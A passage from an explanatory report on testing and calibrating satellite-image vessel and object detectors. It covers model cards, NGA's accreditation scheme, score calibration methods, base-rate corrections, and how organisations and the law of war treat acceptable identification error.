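Here m is the number of detections per image and r is the correlation between results from the same image. If r is 0.2, the 40 detections carry as much information as about 14 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 65% and 98%. A good model card therefore gives the number of images as well as the number of detections.

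This kind of interval describes what would happen if the developer repeated the test in the same conditions, so it does not account for a change of place or season.

### Published results compared with the list

The original model card proposal included two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Neither task has much in common with identifying objects in satellite images. For overhead imagery, readers can go through the published test results from Skylight and from the SpaceNet study of Atlanta line by line, as they would a model card.

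The published F1 score for Skylight's Sentinel-1 ship detector is 0.827. With 1,000 vessels present, a model with that score could find 765 and raise 85 false alarms, or find 900 and raise about 276. Skylight's preference for precision suggests that its model is closer to the first case, but a coastguard budgeting for fuel would want the actual precision and recall. It would also want separate figures for different conditions, like those the xView3 organisers gave for waters near the shore.

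For the Atlanta results, Weir and colleagues report more of the listed items: the place, the date, the exact viewing angles, the overlap rule and scores by angle band. If buildings were spread evenly, the locations held back for testing contained about 25,000 of them, so chance could shift a percentage by less than one point. The results are therefore precise for Atlanta on one winter day, but they provide little evidence of performance elsewhere.

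A band's label can make its test coverage seem broader than it is. The most oblique Atlanta band, for example, has no south-facing view. If a developer tests a model at 41, 43 and 45 degrees and labels the band "over 40", the result is weak evidence of how the model will perform on an image taken at 55 degrees.

### When the band is untested

The last line of the coastguard's card has no result, because the developer never tested the model on oblique images of a rough sea. An officer with such an image may be tempted to use the model's overall accuracy across the four tested bands instead, which was 84% (535 correct out of 640).

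That average depends on how many detections the developer tested in each band. If the developer had tested 20 detections from oblique images of a calm sea instead of 200, with the same 70% correct, the overall figure would have risen to 89% without any change in the model. The average also includes no detections from the untested band, so it is compatible with any accuracy there.

The neighbouring bands, at 70% and 80%, are a better but still limited guide. Unless rough water makes vessels easier to recognise from the side, the officer can reasonably assume that accuracy with both difficulties together is no better than 70%. The true figure could be far lower, so this upper limit is a reason for caution and cannot justify launching the boat.

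A coastguard should decide in advance how to handle detections from untested bands. A sensible default is to have an analyst check the detection, or to order another image in conditions the card covers, rather than act on the model's score alone. The analyst's check is less reliable than usual here, because the analyst is using the same oblique image and may also misread it. The same rule should apply to bands with only a few tests. When a model gets all n detections right, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n ÷ (n + 3.84), so 3 out of 3 is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 44%.

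The coastguard can also start to fill the gap itself. Whenever a patrol or a sharper image confirms what an object was, staff should record the result, the angle and the sea state. These records will make the model look more accurate than it is if crews visit only the detections that an analyst already believes. Following up some randomly chosen detections would correct for this, although it would use up patrols.

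### Performance models

Dividing the results into more bands makes each line more relevant but leaves less evidence to support it. If the coastguard's 640 test detections were spread evenly across the 243 combinations of five conditions with three levels each, each combination would have fewer than three detections.

Military researchers have worked on this problem for decades under the name automatic target recognition (ATR), meaning software that finds and identifies objects in sensor data. *ATR performance modeling concepts* (Ross, Baker and colleagues, 2016) describes a separate model that predicts how this software will perform. The performance model takes in the operating conditions and returns the probability of each report the software might make about what is in an image.

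For a fishing boat seen at 45 degrees off-nadir, for example, a performance model might give a 75% chance that the software reports a vessel, 5% that it reports a fixed structure and 20% that it reports nothing. (These numbers are invented.) A table that gives only precision and recall would not show that some of the missed boats are labelled as structures. An analyst who knew this would be more suspicious of "structures" detected in open water.

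The user never enters every condition. In this case nobody entered the boat's heading, so the performance model has to average over the possible headings. Ross and colleagues call the conditions that the user enters explicit and the ones that the model averages over latent. Suppose the software reports 90% of boats seen broadside and 60% of boats seen from the bow. If both views are equally common, the average is 75%. If fishing boats in the reserve usually point towards the satellite, so that four in five appear bow-on, the average falls to 66%:

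0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

An ordinary accuracy table contains the same kind of average. The coastguard's 70% for oblique images depends on which headings, boat sizes and lighting the test included, and the card may not list them. Ross and colleagues count look-up tables among the building blocks of performance models, alongside formulas and relationships learned from data.

Formulas and learned relationships can estimate accuracy for combinations of conditions that nobody has tested, which a table cannot. If the developer has results at 20, 35 and 50 degrees, a performance model can estimate accuracy at 42. It can also predict the effect of waves in oblique images from their effect in near-vertical ones. That prediction depends on an assumption about how waves and viewing angle interact, and someone still has to check it against real images. The documentation should label predicted figures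 so that readers can tell them from measured ones.

Performance models also differ in the information available to them. In a simulation, the model can use the object's true identity, because the simulation's author put the object there. A performance model that runs alongside the recognition software doesn't have the true identity, but it can use the image and the software's match scores. Someone choosing between two satellite passes has no image yet, so the estimate has to come from information such as the planned angle and the forecast. The coastguard could estimate performance from the planned angle before ordering an image, and from the image itself afterwards.

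The 75% figure is the chance that the software reports a vessel when a boat is there. Users can mistake it for the chance that a boat is there when the software reports one, which is what the duty officer needs to know after receiving a report. Calculating that chance also requires the false-alarm rate and the base rate of boats in the reserve.

A coastguard is unlikely to find a ready-made performance model that suits its needs. Ross and colleagues note that researchers have built many models but that there is rarely one that fits a particular need. *Classifier models for SAR ATR performance prediction* (Scherreik, 2024) describes the traditional models for radar as handcrafted and reliant on specialists' knowledge of the operating conditions. A small agency may find a table with its gaps marked more useful than a model that nobody on its staff can check.

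### NGA's accreditation scheme

A model card is only as reliable as the developer's testing, and a developer selling a model has a reason to present it well. Outside review is one way to address this. The best-known scheme for imagery models is NGA's Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM).

Vice Admiral Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced the accreditation pilot to reporters on 30 August 2024 (Defense Writers Group, 2024). In a press release four days later, NGA (2024) defined accreditation as an evaluation of the methodology and robustness of a programme's development and test procedures. The definition does not mention a minimum accuracy.

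Whitworth hoped the pilot would lead to common standards across the Defense Department, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. He told reporters that NGA would expect a model to be accredited when someone uses it on a military or GEOINT system to support a formal call, such as "confirmed" or "probable". He would not say whether NGA might require accreditation of commercial developers more generally.

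He described the scheme's structure at the Council on Foreign Relations in late 2024. There are four levels, and a model has to pass one before moving to the next:

- At level one, reviewers look at the documentation, the certification of the people involved and the training regimen.
- Level two adds scrutiny of the data that the developer used to build the model.
- Level three compares the model's outputs with its inputs.
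- Whitworth did not describe level four, and said NGA would probably not reach it for a while.

Whitworth said that NGA had based AGAIM on the risk continuum it uses for collateral damage estimation, the US military's step-by-step method for judging how much harm a planned strike could do to civilians and their property. In collateral damage estimation, he explained, a strike moves to the next level when it has not passed the one before, whereas a model moves up in AGAIM because it has passed. An officer used to the older system might therefore read a high AGAIM level as a warning, when it means that the model has passed more scrutiny.

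In 2026 NGA opened the scheme more widely to industry. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that the agency had invited companies into a 90-day process to validate their computer-vision models. In a speech on 3 May, NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026), which covered the same day's events, gave the closing date as 21 July.

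NGA does not appear to have published a list of accredited models or the levels they reached. *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026), published on 17 July, links a new NGA request for information from industry to the agency's accreditation work. The request is on a classified network, and any accreditation results may be there too.

### What a level shows about one angle

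Suppose a supplier tells the coastguard that its model has reached level two, and the duty officer has an image taken at 50 degrees off-nadir. At most, the officer can infer from the level which questions the supplier should be able to answer. The level doesn't include an accuracy figure for that image.

A model at level one should have documentation, so the coastguard can ask for the model card and look for a band of angles that includes 50 degrees. At level two, reviewers have examined the training data. If the supplier will share what they saw, the coastguard can find out whether the developer trained the model on any oblique images. This is useful because models usually do badly at angles far from those they were trained on, but it doesn't measure how well this model performs at 50 degrees.

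Level three comes closest to assessing accuracy, because reviewers look at what the model produces from given inputs. Whitworth doesn't say whether they do this separately for each viewing angle. If they use one mixed set of images, a model could pass because of its near-vertical results, as in the invented example, where the overall figure is 84% but the figure for oblique images is 70%. Neither his remarks nor the press release gives a pass mark for any level.

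SpaceNews reports that firms with accredited models could have an advantage in winning contracts, since the models would count as vetted for operational use. This gives companies a good reason to document their work. It could also lead buyers to assume that a model was vetted for every condition, and ninety days is probably too short to test many combinations of angle, season and place. In some cases, NGA may also be reviewing its own work, since it runs its own models in Maven and Whitworth said it would hold itself to the same expectation of accreditation.

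Accreditation is still useful to the coastguard because it makes it more likely that the counts on the card are real and that the developer kept the test images separate from the training images, which a small agency would struggle to check for itself. But if the card gives no counts for oblique images of a rough sea, a detection in such an image goes to an analyst, whatever the model's accreditation level.

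## Turning scores into probabilities for each condition

Detections scoring about 0.9 on the coastguard's model card were correct between 70% and 93% of the time, depending on the viewing angle and sea conditions. Calibration turns a score into a probability by checking how often past detections with similar scores were correct. A coastguard can calibrate a model it has bought, because the method needs only the scores, the true identity of each object and the conditions in each image.

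### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

A neural network outputs a raw number for each label it might give, and a formula converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) how the scores become too high. After a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce its penalty by pushing the scores for the correct labels closer to 1. This process doesn't ensure that labels with a score of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten on new images.

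Guo and colleagues tested networks that classify whole photographs or documents. In most cases the scores differed from actual accuracy by an average of 4 to 10 percentage points. For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, the difference was 16.5 points, mostly because the scores were too high.

*VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer network designs, including vision transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated. A buyer still has to measure a network's calibration, because it could be good or poor.

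Scores are even less dependable in models that search for objects that a user describes in words. In tests on plant images, *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) found that the same object could score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another. An agency that changes the wording therefore needs to recalibrate the scores.

### From labelled detections to a correction

The coastguard first collects detections and establishes what each object really was. As in testing, the images must not come from the training set, a point *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) makes about calibration.

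The next step is to group the detections by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. The last row of the invented table below contains the 640 detections from the model card.

| Score | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 400 | 0.40 | 120 | 30% | 10 points |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 300 | 0.60 | 150 | 50% | 10 points |
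| 0.7 to 0.85 | 260 | 0.78 | 182 | 70% | 8 points |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 640 | 0.90 | 535 | 84% | 6 points |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with the average score along the bottom and the share correct up the side. If the scores were perfect probabilities, every point would lie on the diagonal. All four points here lie below it, so the model is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many detections each point represents, so a reader also needs the counts.

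Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (detections in group ÷ all detections) × |share correct − average score|

The ECE for this table is 8.2 points, though this depends partly on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups. *Beyond Classification* (2023) avoids boundaries by estimating a smooth curve.

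The last step is to fit a correction. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, first converts the score s into log-odds, z = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), and then divides by a number T, called the temperature:

calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))

A computer chooses the temperature, T, that best fits the labelled detections. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With T = 1.33, a score of 0.9 becomes 84%, which matches the table. But a score of 0.4 rises to 42%, although only 30% of those detections were correct. Temperature scaling can't lower both scores, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged and moves the scores on either side of it in opposite directions.

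Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down:

calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

With a = 0.95 and b = −0.46, the four average scores in the table become 30%, 48%, 68% and 84%, all within about two percentage points of the observed shares. Isotonic regression is even more flexible because it can fit any step function that never falls as the score rises, but it can easily overfit a small set of labelled detections.

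In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the 16.5-point error to 1.3 points, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0. *VOLTA* cites a 2019 evaluation in which Platt and temperature scaling left larger errors than earlier tests had reported.

None of these methods makes a model better at telling boats from rocks. If 10% of the candidates in an area are vessels, a model that gives every candidate a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it doesn't help an officer decide where to send the boat. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reports the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a correct detection as 1 and a false alarm as 0. Lower is better, and a model that separates boats from rocks scores lower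 than one that doesn't.

### What is different about detectors

A classifier gives an answer for every image, but a detector scores only the objects it reports, so a missed boat has no score to correct. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) therefore calibrates scores against precision and notes that they can't be calibrated against recall using only a detector's output. An officer can't use a detection's calibrated probability of 93% to estimate how many boats the model missed.

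An officer also cannot turn the absence of detections into a probability that the sea is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports an attempt to do this using the scores of two common detectors. For test areas of one size, the calibration error was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.002. When the researchers applied the same correction to areas of other sizes, the error returned to roughly its original level.

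Calibration also depends on what counts as a correct detection. Küppers and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on everyday photographs. Its calibration error was 19 points when a box needed an overlap of 0.6 with the true outline to count as correct, and 32 points when it needed 0.75. The scores were the same, but fewer boxes passed the stricter test.

The overlap rule is particularly unsuitable for small objects, because a box that is one pixel off can fail the test. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) found a similar problem with people who appear tiny in infrared drone images, and replaced overlap with a measure that does not depend on object size. For ships, a limit in metres avoids the problem.

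Filtering also affects calibration. A detector often draws several boxes round one object, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box and discards those that overlap it heavily, and it usually discards low-scoring boxes too. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that these steps could change Faster R-CNN's scores for objects from too low to too high. The coastguard should therefore calibrate the scores of the detections that reach the officer's screen, and do so again if the supplier changes the filter.

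Researchers have not always followed this principle in their own tests. Oksuz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, argued for judging a detector at the score cut-off its users would apply. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found that common tests measured calibration on one set of detections and accuracy on another. Kuzucu and colleagues measured both on the set a user would see.

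This change affected a dispute about whether developers should build calibration into training. Munir and colleagues (2023) reported in *Bridging Precision and Confidence* that their training method beat strong alternatives on six image datasets. But Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression, applied to a similar detector after ordinary training, had a calibration error more than 7 points lower than Cal-DETR, a later training method. They used everyday photographs, so the advantage may differ for satellite images. The result is still encouraging for a coastguard that buys its model and can correct the scores but not retrain the network.

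### One correction for every angle

Suppose the coastguard fits a single correction to all its test detections. A score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 84%, which is right on average. The table compares that figure with the results for each condition band.

| Off-nadir angle and sea | Detections | Share correct | Probability shown | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25°, calm | 300 | 93% | 84% | 9 points too low |
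| 25° to 40°, calm | 40 | 90% | 84% | 6 points too low |
| Over 40°, calm | 200 | 70% | 84% | 14 points too high |
| Up to 25°, rough | 100 | 80% | 84% | 4 points too high |

The probability is wrong in every band, by an average of almost 10 points, although the ECE for these 640 detections is zero. An officer would trust oblique images too much and near-vertical ones too little. The Brier score does show the difference, at 0.137 with the single correction and 0.127 with a separate correction for each band.

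Küppers and colleagues found the same kind of hidden error in real detectors, with box size as the condition. They fitted their corrections on 70% of a set of labelled photographs, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. For the SSD detector, a correction based on the score alone left an ECE of only 1.3 points. When they grouped the detections by box width and height as well as by score, the same correction reduced the error only from 11.4 points to 10.7. A correction that also used width and height reduced it to 4.7.

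The paper warns against comparing the 1.3 with the 10.7 directly, because more groups mean fewer detections in each and a noisier result. The 10.7 and 4.7 can be compared fairly because both use the same groups. The benefit varied between detectors. For Faster R-CNN, the score-only correction was already down to about 5.2 points by this measure, and including box size reduced it only to about 3.7.

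### Separate corrections, or angle as an input

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate correction for each condition band. The officer looks up the image's angle and sea state, then reads the probability from the matching table. Anyone can check each table against the test counts, and a poor result in one band doesn't affect the others.

Correcting scores separately for each condition takes a lot of data. If the true share correct is 70%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 detections (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05²). Four score groups in each of five condition bands make 20 cells, so the coastguard might need up to 6,400 labelled detections. It would need more if many of them came from the same few images.

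The alternative is to make the condition an input to the correction. For viewing angle, the coastguard can extend Platt scaling by one term:

calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a × z + b + c × angle)))

This formula has only three numbers to fit, and every labelled detection helps to fit them. Suppose the near-vertical test images averaged 15 degrees from vertical and the oblique ones 48 degrees. A line through 93% and 70% on the log-odds scale then gives 86% for a score of 0.9 at 30 degrees. That is within the model card's 77% to 96% interval for the middle band.

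The formula treats each extra degree as having the same effect on the log-odds. Shaya's radar tests suggest that this can be badly wrong, because the same 15-degree change reduced accuracy far more at some angles than at others. The formula will also give 55% for an image taken at 60 degrees, whether or not anyone has tested the model at that angle, so the software should not show a probability outside the tested range.

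Küppers and colleagues' results show how quickly more inputs require more data. Their fullest correction used five inputs: the score and the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. Dividing each input into three levels produces a table of 243 cells, whereas their simplest formula has six numbers to fit, and a version that also lets the inputs affect one another has 61. For SSD, the 61-number formula left an error of 5.1 points and the table left 7.7. When the score was the only input, the table did best. They recommend tables for a few inputs or a very large dataset, and formulas otherwise.

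A coastguard with a few hundred detections per band could compromise by using the same a in every band but fitting b separately. Five bands would then need six numbers instead of ten. This assumes that a given rise in score raises the log-odds by the same amount in every band, which the coastguard can check with a reliability diagram for each band.

Either approach can change the order of detections. A near-vertical detection with a score of 0.8 may get a higher probability than an oblique one with a score of 0.9. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) notes this possibility for corrections that use a box's position or size. A duty officer who works down a list should therefore sort it by calibrated probability, not the original score.

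### When conditions change after calibration

Both approaches need labelled detections from the conditions in which the coastguard will use the model. Ovadia and colleagues measured what happens without such data. They trained networks to classify ordinary photographs, fitted the temperature on undistorted ones, and then tested the networks on photographs altered by 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each.

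On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, temperature scaling reduced the median ECE across the distortions from 12.7 points to 4.9, but the error was still 18 points or more for a quarter of them. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks worked better, with a median of 3.7 points and an error of 11 or more for the worst quarter. Most of that benefit came from the first five networks. A developer could offer an averaged model, using several times as much computation, but a coastguard with one finished model cannot do the averaging alone.

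Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran similar tests on satellite and aerial images. They added a small classifier to each of 16 image networks and fitted the temperature on 400 clean images from each collection. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images. At the third of five cloud strengths, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Networks first trained on satellite or aerial images had an ECE of 40.0 points without temperature scaling and 40.3 with it.

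Temperature scaling helped somewhat in the 2019 tests but not at all under this cloud. One likely reason is that Lehmann and colleagues' networks were already well calibrated on clean images, with errors of 3 or 4 points. The temperature fitted to those images therefore changed the scores very little, even when cloud made them far too high.

Using a Gaussian process as the final stage roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. An operator who mostly receives clear images might therefore lose more than they gain from using it.

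The scores also became less useful for deciding what to send to an analyst. Lehmann and colleagues set aside the 10% of images with the lowest scores, as an agency might for human review. This raised accuracy on the remaining images when they were clean, but the benefit disappeared as the distortion became severe. Many wrong answers had high scores, so a rule that sends only low-scoring images to an analyst would miss them. The image's angle, cloud cover and sea state are better grounds for referral because they don't depend on the model's scores.

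These experiments are limited evidence about vessel detection because both teams classified whole images, added the distortions artificially, and did not vary the satellite's viewing angle. There is also little published evidence on the calibration of satellite models. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on general-purpose satellite-image models and found no calibration measure in any of them.

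Tests of object detectors, mostly on driving scenes, support the same conclusion. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that corrections fitted in good conditions did little better than no correction when the researchers degraded the sensor data. Corrections that also used a measure of how closely each detection resembled familiar data did better, including when the researchers fitted them in Boston and tested them in Singapore. Such a measure might help a coastguard flag unusual images, but it has not replaced local testing. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, concludes that recalibrating without labelled examples from the new setting is difficult.

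Correcting the scores cannot restore the accuracy a detector loses in poor conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test by Kuzucu and colleagues on foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved calibration, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately than in clear weather. A calibrated 70% is still useful to the coastguard as a sign that the detection may need another look.

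### Correcting for a different base rate

Precision falls where vessels are rarer, so a probability calibrated in one stretch of sea can be too high in another. If only the base rate differs, the coastguard can correct the probability without new images.

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

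Suppose the coastguard calibrated a detection at 93% in a port approach where half the candidates were genuine vessels. In a remote reserve, one candidate in twenty is genuine.

1. The old odds are 0.93 ÷ 0.07, or 13.3 to 1.
2. The old base-rate odds are 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. The new ones are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053.
3. The new odds are 13.3 × 0.053, or 0.70.
4. The new probability is 0.70 ÷ 1.70, or about 41%.

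The probability that an oblique detection is correct would fall from 70% in the port approach to about 11%. The coastguard should correct for viewing angle before base rate, because the base-rate calculation starts from the probability for the detection's viewing-angle band.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule: the odds after seeing a score equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how often real vessels get that score, divided by how often other objects do. With equal numbers of vessels and other objects, the base-rate odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio equals the odds after seeing the score, 13.3. Küppers and colleagues also assume equal numbers when they derive their corrections.

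The calculation is valid only if the likelihood ratio is the same in the reserve as in the port. This holds if vessels are as likely to get a score of 0.9 as they were in the port, and so are non-vessels such as rocks, waves and icebergs. If small icebergs in the reserve get this score twice as often as the port's false candidates did, the ratio halves and the probability falls from 41% to 26%. The base-rate correction does not account for this change, so detecting it requires labelled detections from the reserve.

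The coastguard also has to estimate the new base rate, and the probability is sensitive to that estimate. The detection has a 60% chance of being correct if one candidate in ten is genuine, but only a 21% chance if one in fifty is. An officer should see that range when the estimate is uncertain. Patrol records can narrow it if they include some randomly chosen candidates.

Removing detections that match an AIS signal also lowers the base rate of vessels among those that remain. Suppose a test area contained 100 vessels and 100 other objects, and 90 of the vessels were broadcasting. After the software removes the matches, 10 vessels and 100 other objects remain. If dark vessels look like broadcasting ones, a detection calibrated at 93% on the full set has only a 57% chance of being correct when it has no AIS match. The coastguard in the patrol-boat example calibrated its model on detections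 from the same reserve that also had no AIS match, so its 93% and 70% figures need no further correction.

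## Who decides how much error is acceptable

If the coastguard's duty officer sends the boat to every oblique detection with a 70% chance of being correct, about three trips in ten will find no vessel. The officer can't tell from the test data whether that is too many. An agency with one boat and little fuel might think so, while one guarding the last breeding ground of a rare fish might not, even if both use the same model and trust the same model card.

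### Three separate jobs

Setting a limit on error involves three jobs, usually best done by different people. The developer or an independent tester states the error rate. Someone who knows the operation judges the consequences, such as what else the boat could be doing and how much a poacher could catch before the next patrol. The decision authority then accepts or refuses the risk.

Evidence can correct estimates of the error rate and the consequences. More test images may show that the true figure is 65%, and the patrol log may show that a wasted trip costs more than expected. But accepting the risk is a commitment, so the person who makes it must have the right to do so and must answer for the result.

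Problems arise when suppliers or analysts help decide how much error is acceptable without realising it. A supplier that hides every detection scoring below 0.5 has decided which possible vessels the coastguard will ignore, perhaps without knowing how much harm a missed vessel could cause. An analyst who thinks commanders are too quick to launch may report a 70% detection as 50%. If the commander has already set a cautious threshold, they have both allowed for the same concern, and the commander has no way of knowing. Analysts should report the figure they believe and leave it to the commander to set a cautious threshold.

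### Grading uses by consequence

An organisation can set different error limits for different uses of a detection. It can grade the uses by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it, then assign each grade a decision authority and a minimum check. The table shows a scheme the coastguard might adopt, which is an illustration and not a published standard.

| Use of the detection | Cost of a false alarm | Who may accept the risk | Minimum check |
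|---|---|---|---|
| Cue an analyst | A minute of the analyst's time | Analyst on shift | Software removes duplicates and charted rocks |
| Redirect a sensor | The price of the image, and whatever the sensor would otherwise have recorded | Collection manager | Analyst looks at the crop and the AIS records |
| Send a patrol | Fuel, crew time and the boat's absence from other work | Duty officer | Model card covers the image's conditions, and the calibrated probability exceeds the action threshold |
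| Use force | Possibly injury or death | A commander whom the law authorises | Crew identify the vessel on the scene, from evidence other than the model's label |

The last row excludes the model's label, however high its probability, because a shot cannot be recalled the way a patrol boat can.

The number of detections matters as well as how serious each mistake is. If a fifth of Skylight's 54,713 radar detections in one week were false and each took a minute to dismiss, analysts would spend about 182 hours dismissing them. A use where a single mistake seems harmless may therefore still need a threshold if there are many detections.

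One detection can pass through all four grades, and its label can become more definite as it does. The analyst writes "possible vessel", the order for a second image lists a "vessel", and the patrol's briefing describes a "suspect vessel", although nobody has added any evidence since the model drew its box. The coastguard can help prevent this by requiring each new decision authority to note what has been learned since the last decision.

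Dismissing a detection risks missing a real object, so someone also needs the authority to accept that risk. In routine fisheries work, this can reasonably be the analyst on shift. During a search for a liferaft, the coastguard might require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a detection, because people could die if the dismissal is wrong.

### The law on doubt and precautions

When an armed force considers an attack, international law limits the errors it may accept about who or what the target is. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and has 174 states parties. The United States is not a party, but it accepts some of the same rules as customary law.

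Article 48 of the Protocol sets out the principle of distinction, which limits attacks to military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A correct label therefore does not always establish that an object is a military objective, since a correctly identified truck may be carrying flour for civilians.

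Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. States generally read "feasible" as whatever is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Ordering a second image may be feasible when there is time and a satellite is available, but soldiers under fire have fewer options.

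Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when there is doubt about whether an enemy is using them for military action. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. The United Kingdom, for example, applies it only when the doubt is substantial.

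The 2015 edition of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual denied that customary law presumed civilian status for persons or objects, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a legal commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute. The July 2023 revision reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective.

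The commentary relays an objection by Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two specialists in the law of war. Under the Protocol, the presumption applies only when there is doubt. The revised Manual seems to make it the starting point for every decision, which could restrict attackers more than the treaty does. But starting with the presumption is more natural for someone reading a model's output. The object is protected from attack until the evidence removes that protection, and the box the model draws around it is only part of the evidence.

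The Manual allows attacks despite some doubt. The decision-maker must honestly believe that the target is a military objective, base that belief on the available information rather than mere speculation, and take feasible precautions to check it. What counts as reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

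The commentary criticises the Manual for treating practices that reduce cognitive bias, such as training and having colleagues challenge a judgement, as extra precautions that the law does not require. It argues that if a force knows that bias leads to misidentification, and knows what reduces it, using the remedy is surely part of taking feasible precautions. The same reasoning could apply to a model card, which documents a model's accuracy. If an officer has a card showing that the model is often wrong in oblique images, and reading it takes a minute, reading it would seem to be a feasible precaution.

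### Positive identification and reasonable certainty

US forces usually set the identification requirement in rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when troops may use force. The card that American ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003 required positive identification before they engaged a target, defined as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who lacked that certainty had to contact the next higher commander for a decision, and the requirement still applied. The same rule would be sensible for a coastguard.

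"Reasonable" means that a competent person with the same information could hold the belief, so sincerity alone isn't enough. "Certainty" requires more than suspicion. Policy can set a stricter standard than reasonable certainty. In 2013 the White House announced a standard of "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, covering both the presence of the target and the absence of harm to non-combatants. Neither standard came with a percentage.

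None of the public texts described here gives a threshold for acceptable error. The Manual's reason is that the law of war sets no fixed standard of evidence or proof. What is reasonable for a planned attack on a warehouse, with a week to gather information, differs from what is reasonable when a missile is a minute away.

The legal test also covers more than a model's probability measures. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 98% chance that an object is a truck, and other intelligence suggests that 70% of the trucks at that site carry military supplies. The chance that the object is a truck carrying military supplies is about 69% (0.98 × 0.7). An officer who took the 98% as the degree of positive identification would be far too confident, even though the model was working correctly.

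The public record is also incomplete, because armed forces keep many rules of engagement secret. A classified document could therefore contain a figure for acceptable error. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised edition of US joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The only public edition dates from 2018.

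### Should the standard be a number?

A numerical standard would make decisions easier to compare. Two officers may both believe they are reasonably certain when one means 75% and the other 95%, and their reports wouldn't show the difference. Testers also need a number, because they can't test a model against "reasonable". After an attack, investigators could compare the recorded probability with the standard and check whether similar decisions had been right as often as the standard required.

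Opponents can reply that most of the evidence used to decide on an attack has no calibrated probability. An informant's report, an intercepted call and a pattern of vehicle movements have no equivalent of the coastguard's 200 tested detections. Officers would have to invent figures for them, and the total would look more exact than it was. The Articles of War commentary also describes it as inappropriate to apply courtroom ideas of evidence and proof to targeting, where decisions may rest on information that no court would admit.

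A numerical standard could also become a quota of permitted mistakes. If a force attacked 2,000 targets, each with a 95% chance of being military, it should expect to hit about 100 that were not. Opponents of a numerical standard find it alarming to authorise this in writing. Supporters can answer that a verbal standard may lead to as many mistakes, or more, without anyone having to consider the total.

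The usefulness of a calibrated probability depends on the kind of target. It may give an attacker most of what they need to know about the identity of a distinctive type of air-defence radar, in conditions that testers have covered. For a pickup truck, the important facts are who is inside and what they are doing, and accuracy tables for vehicle recognition contain almost nothing about either.

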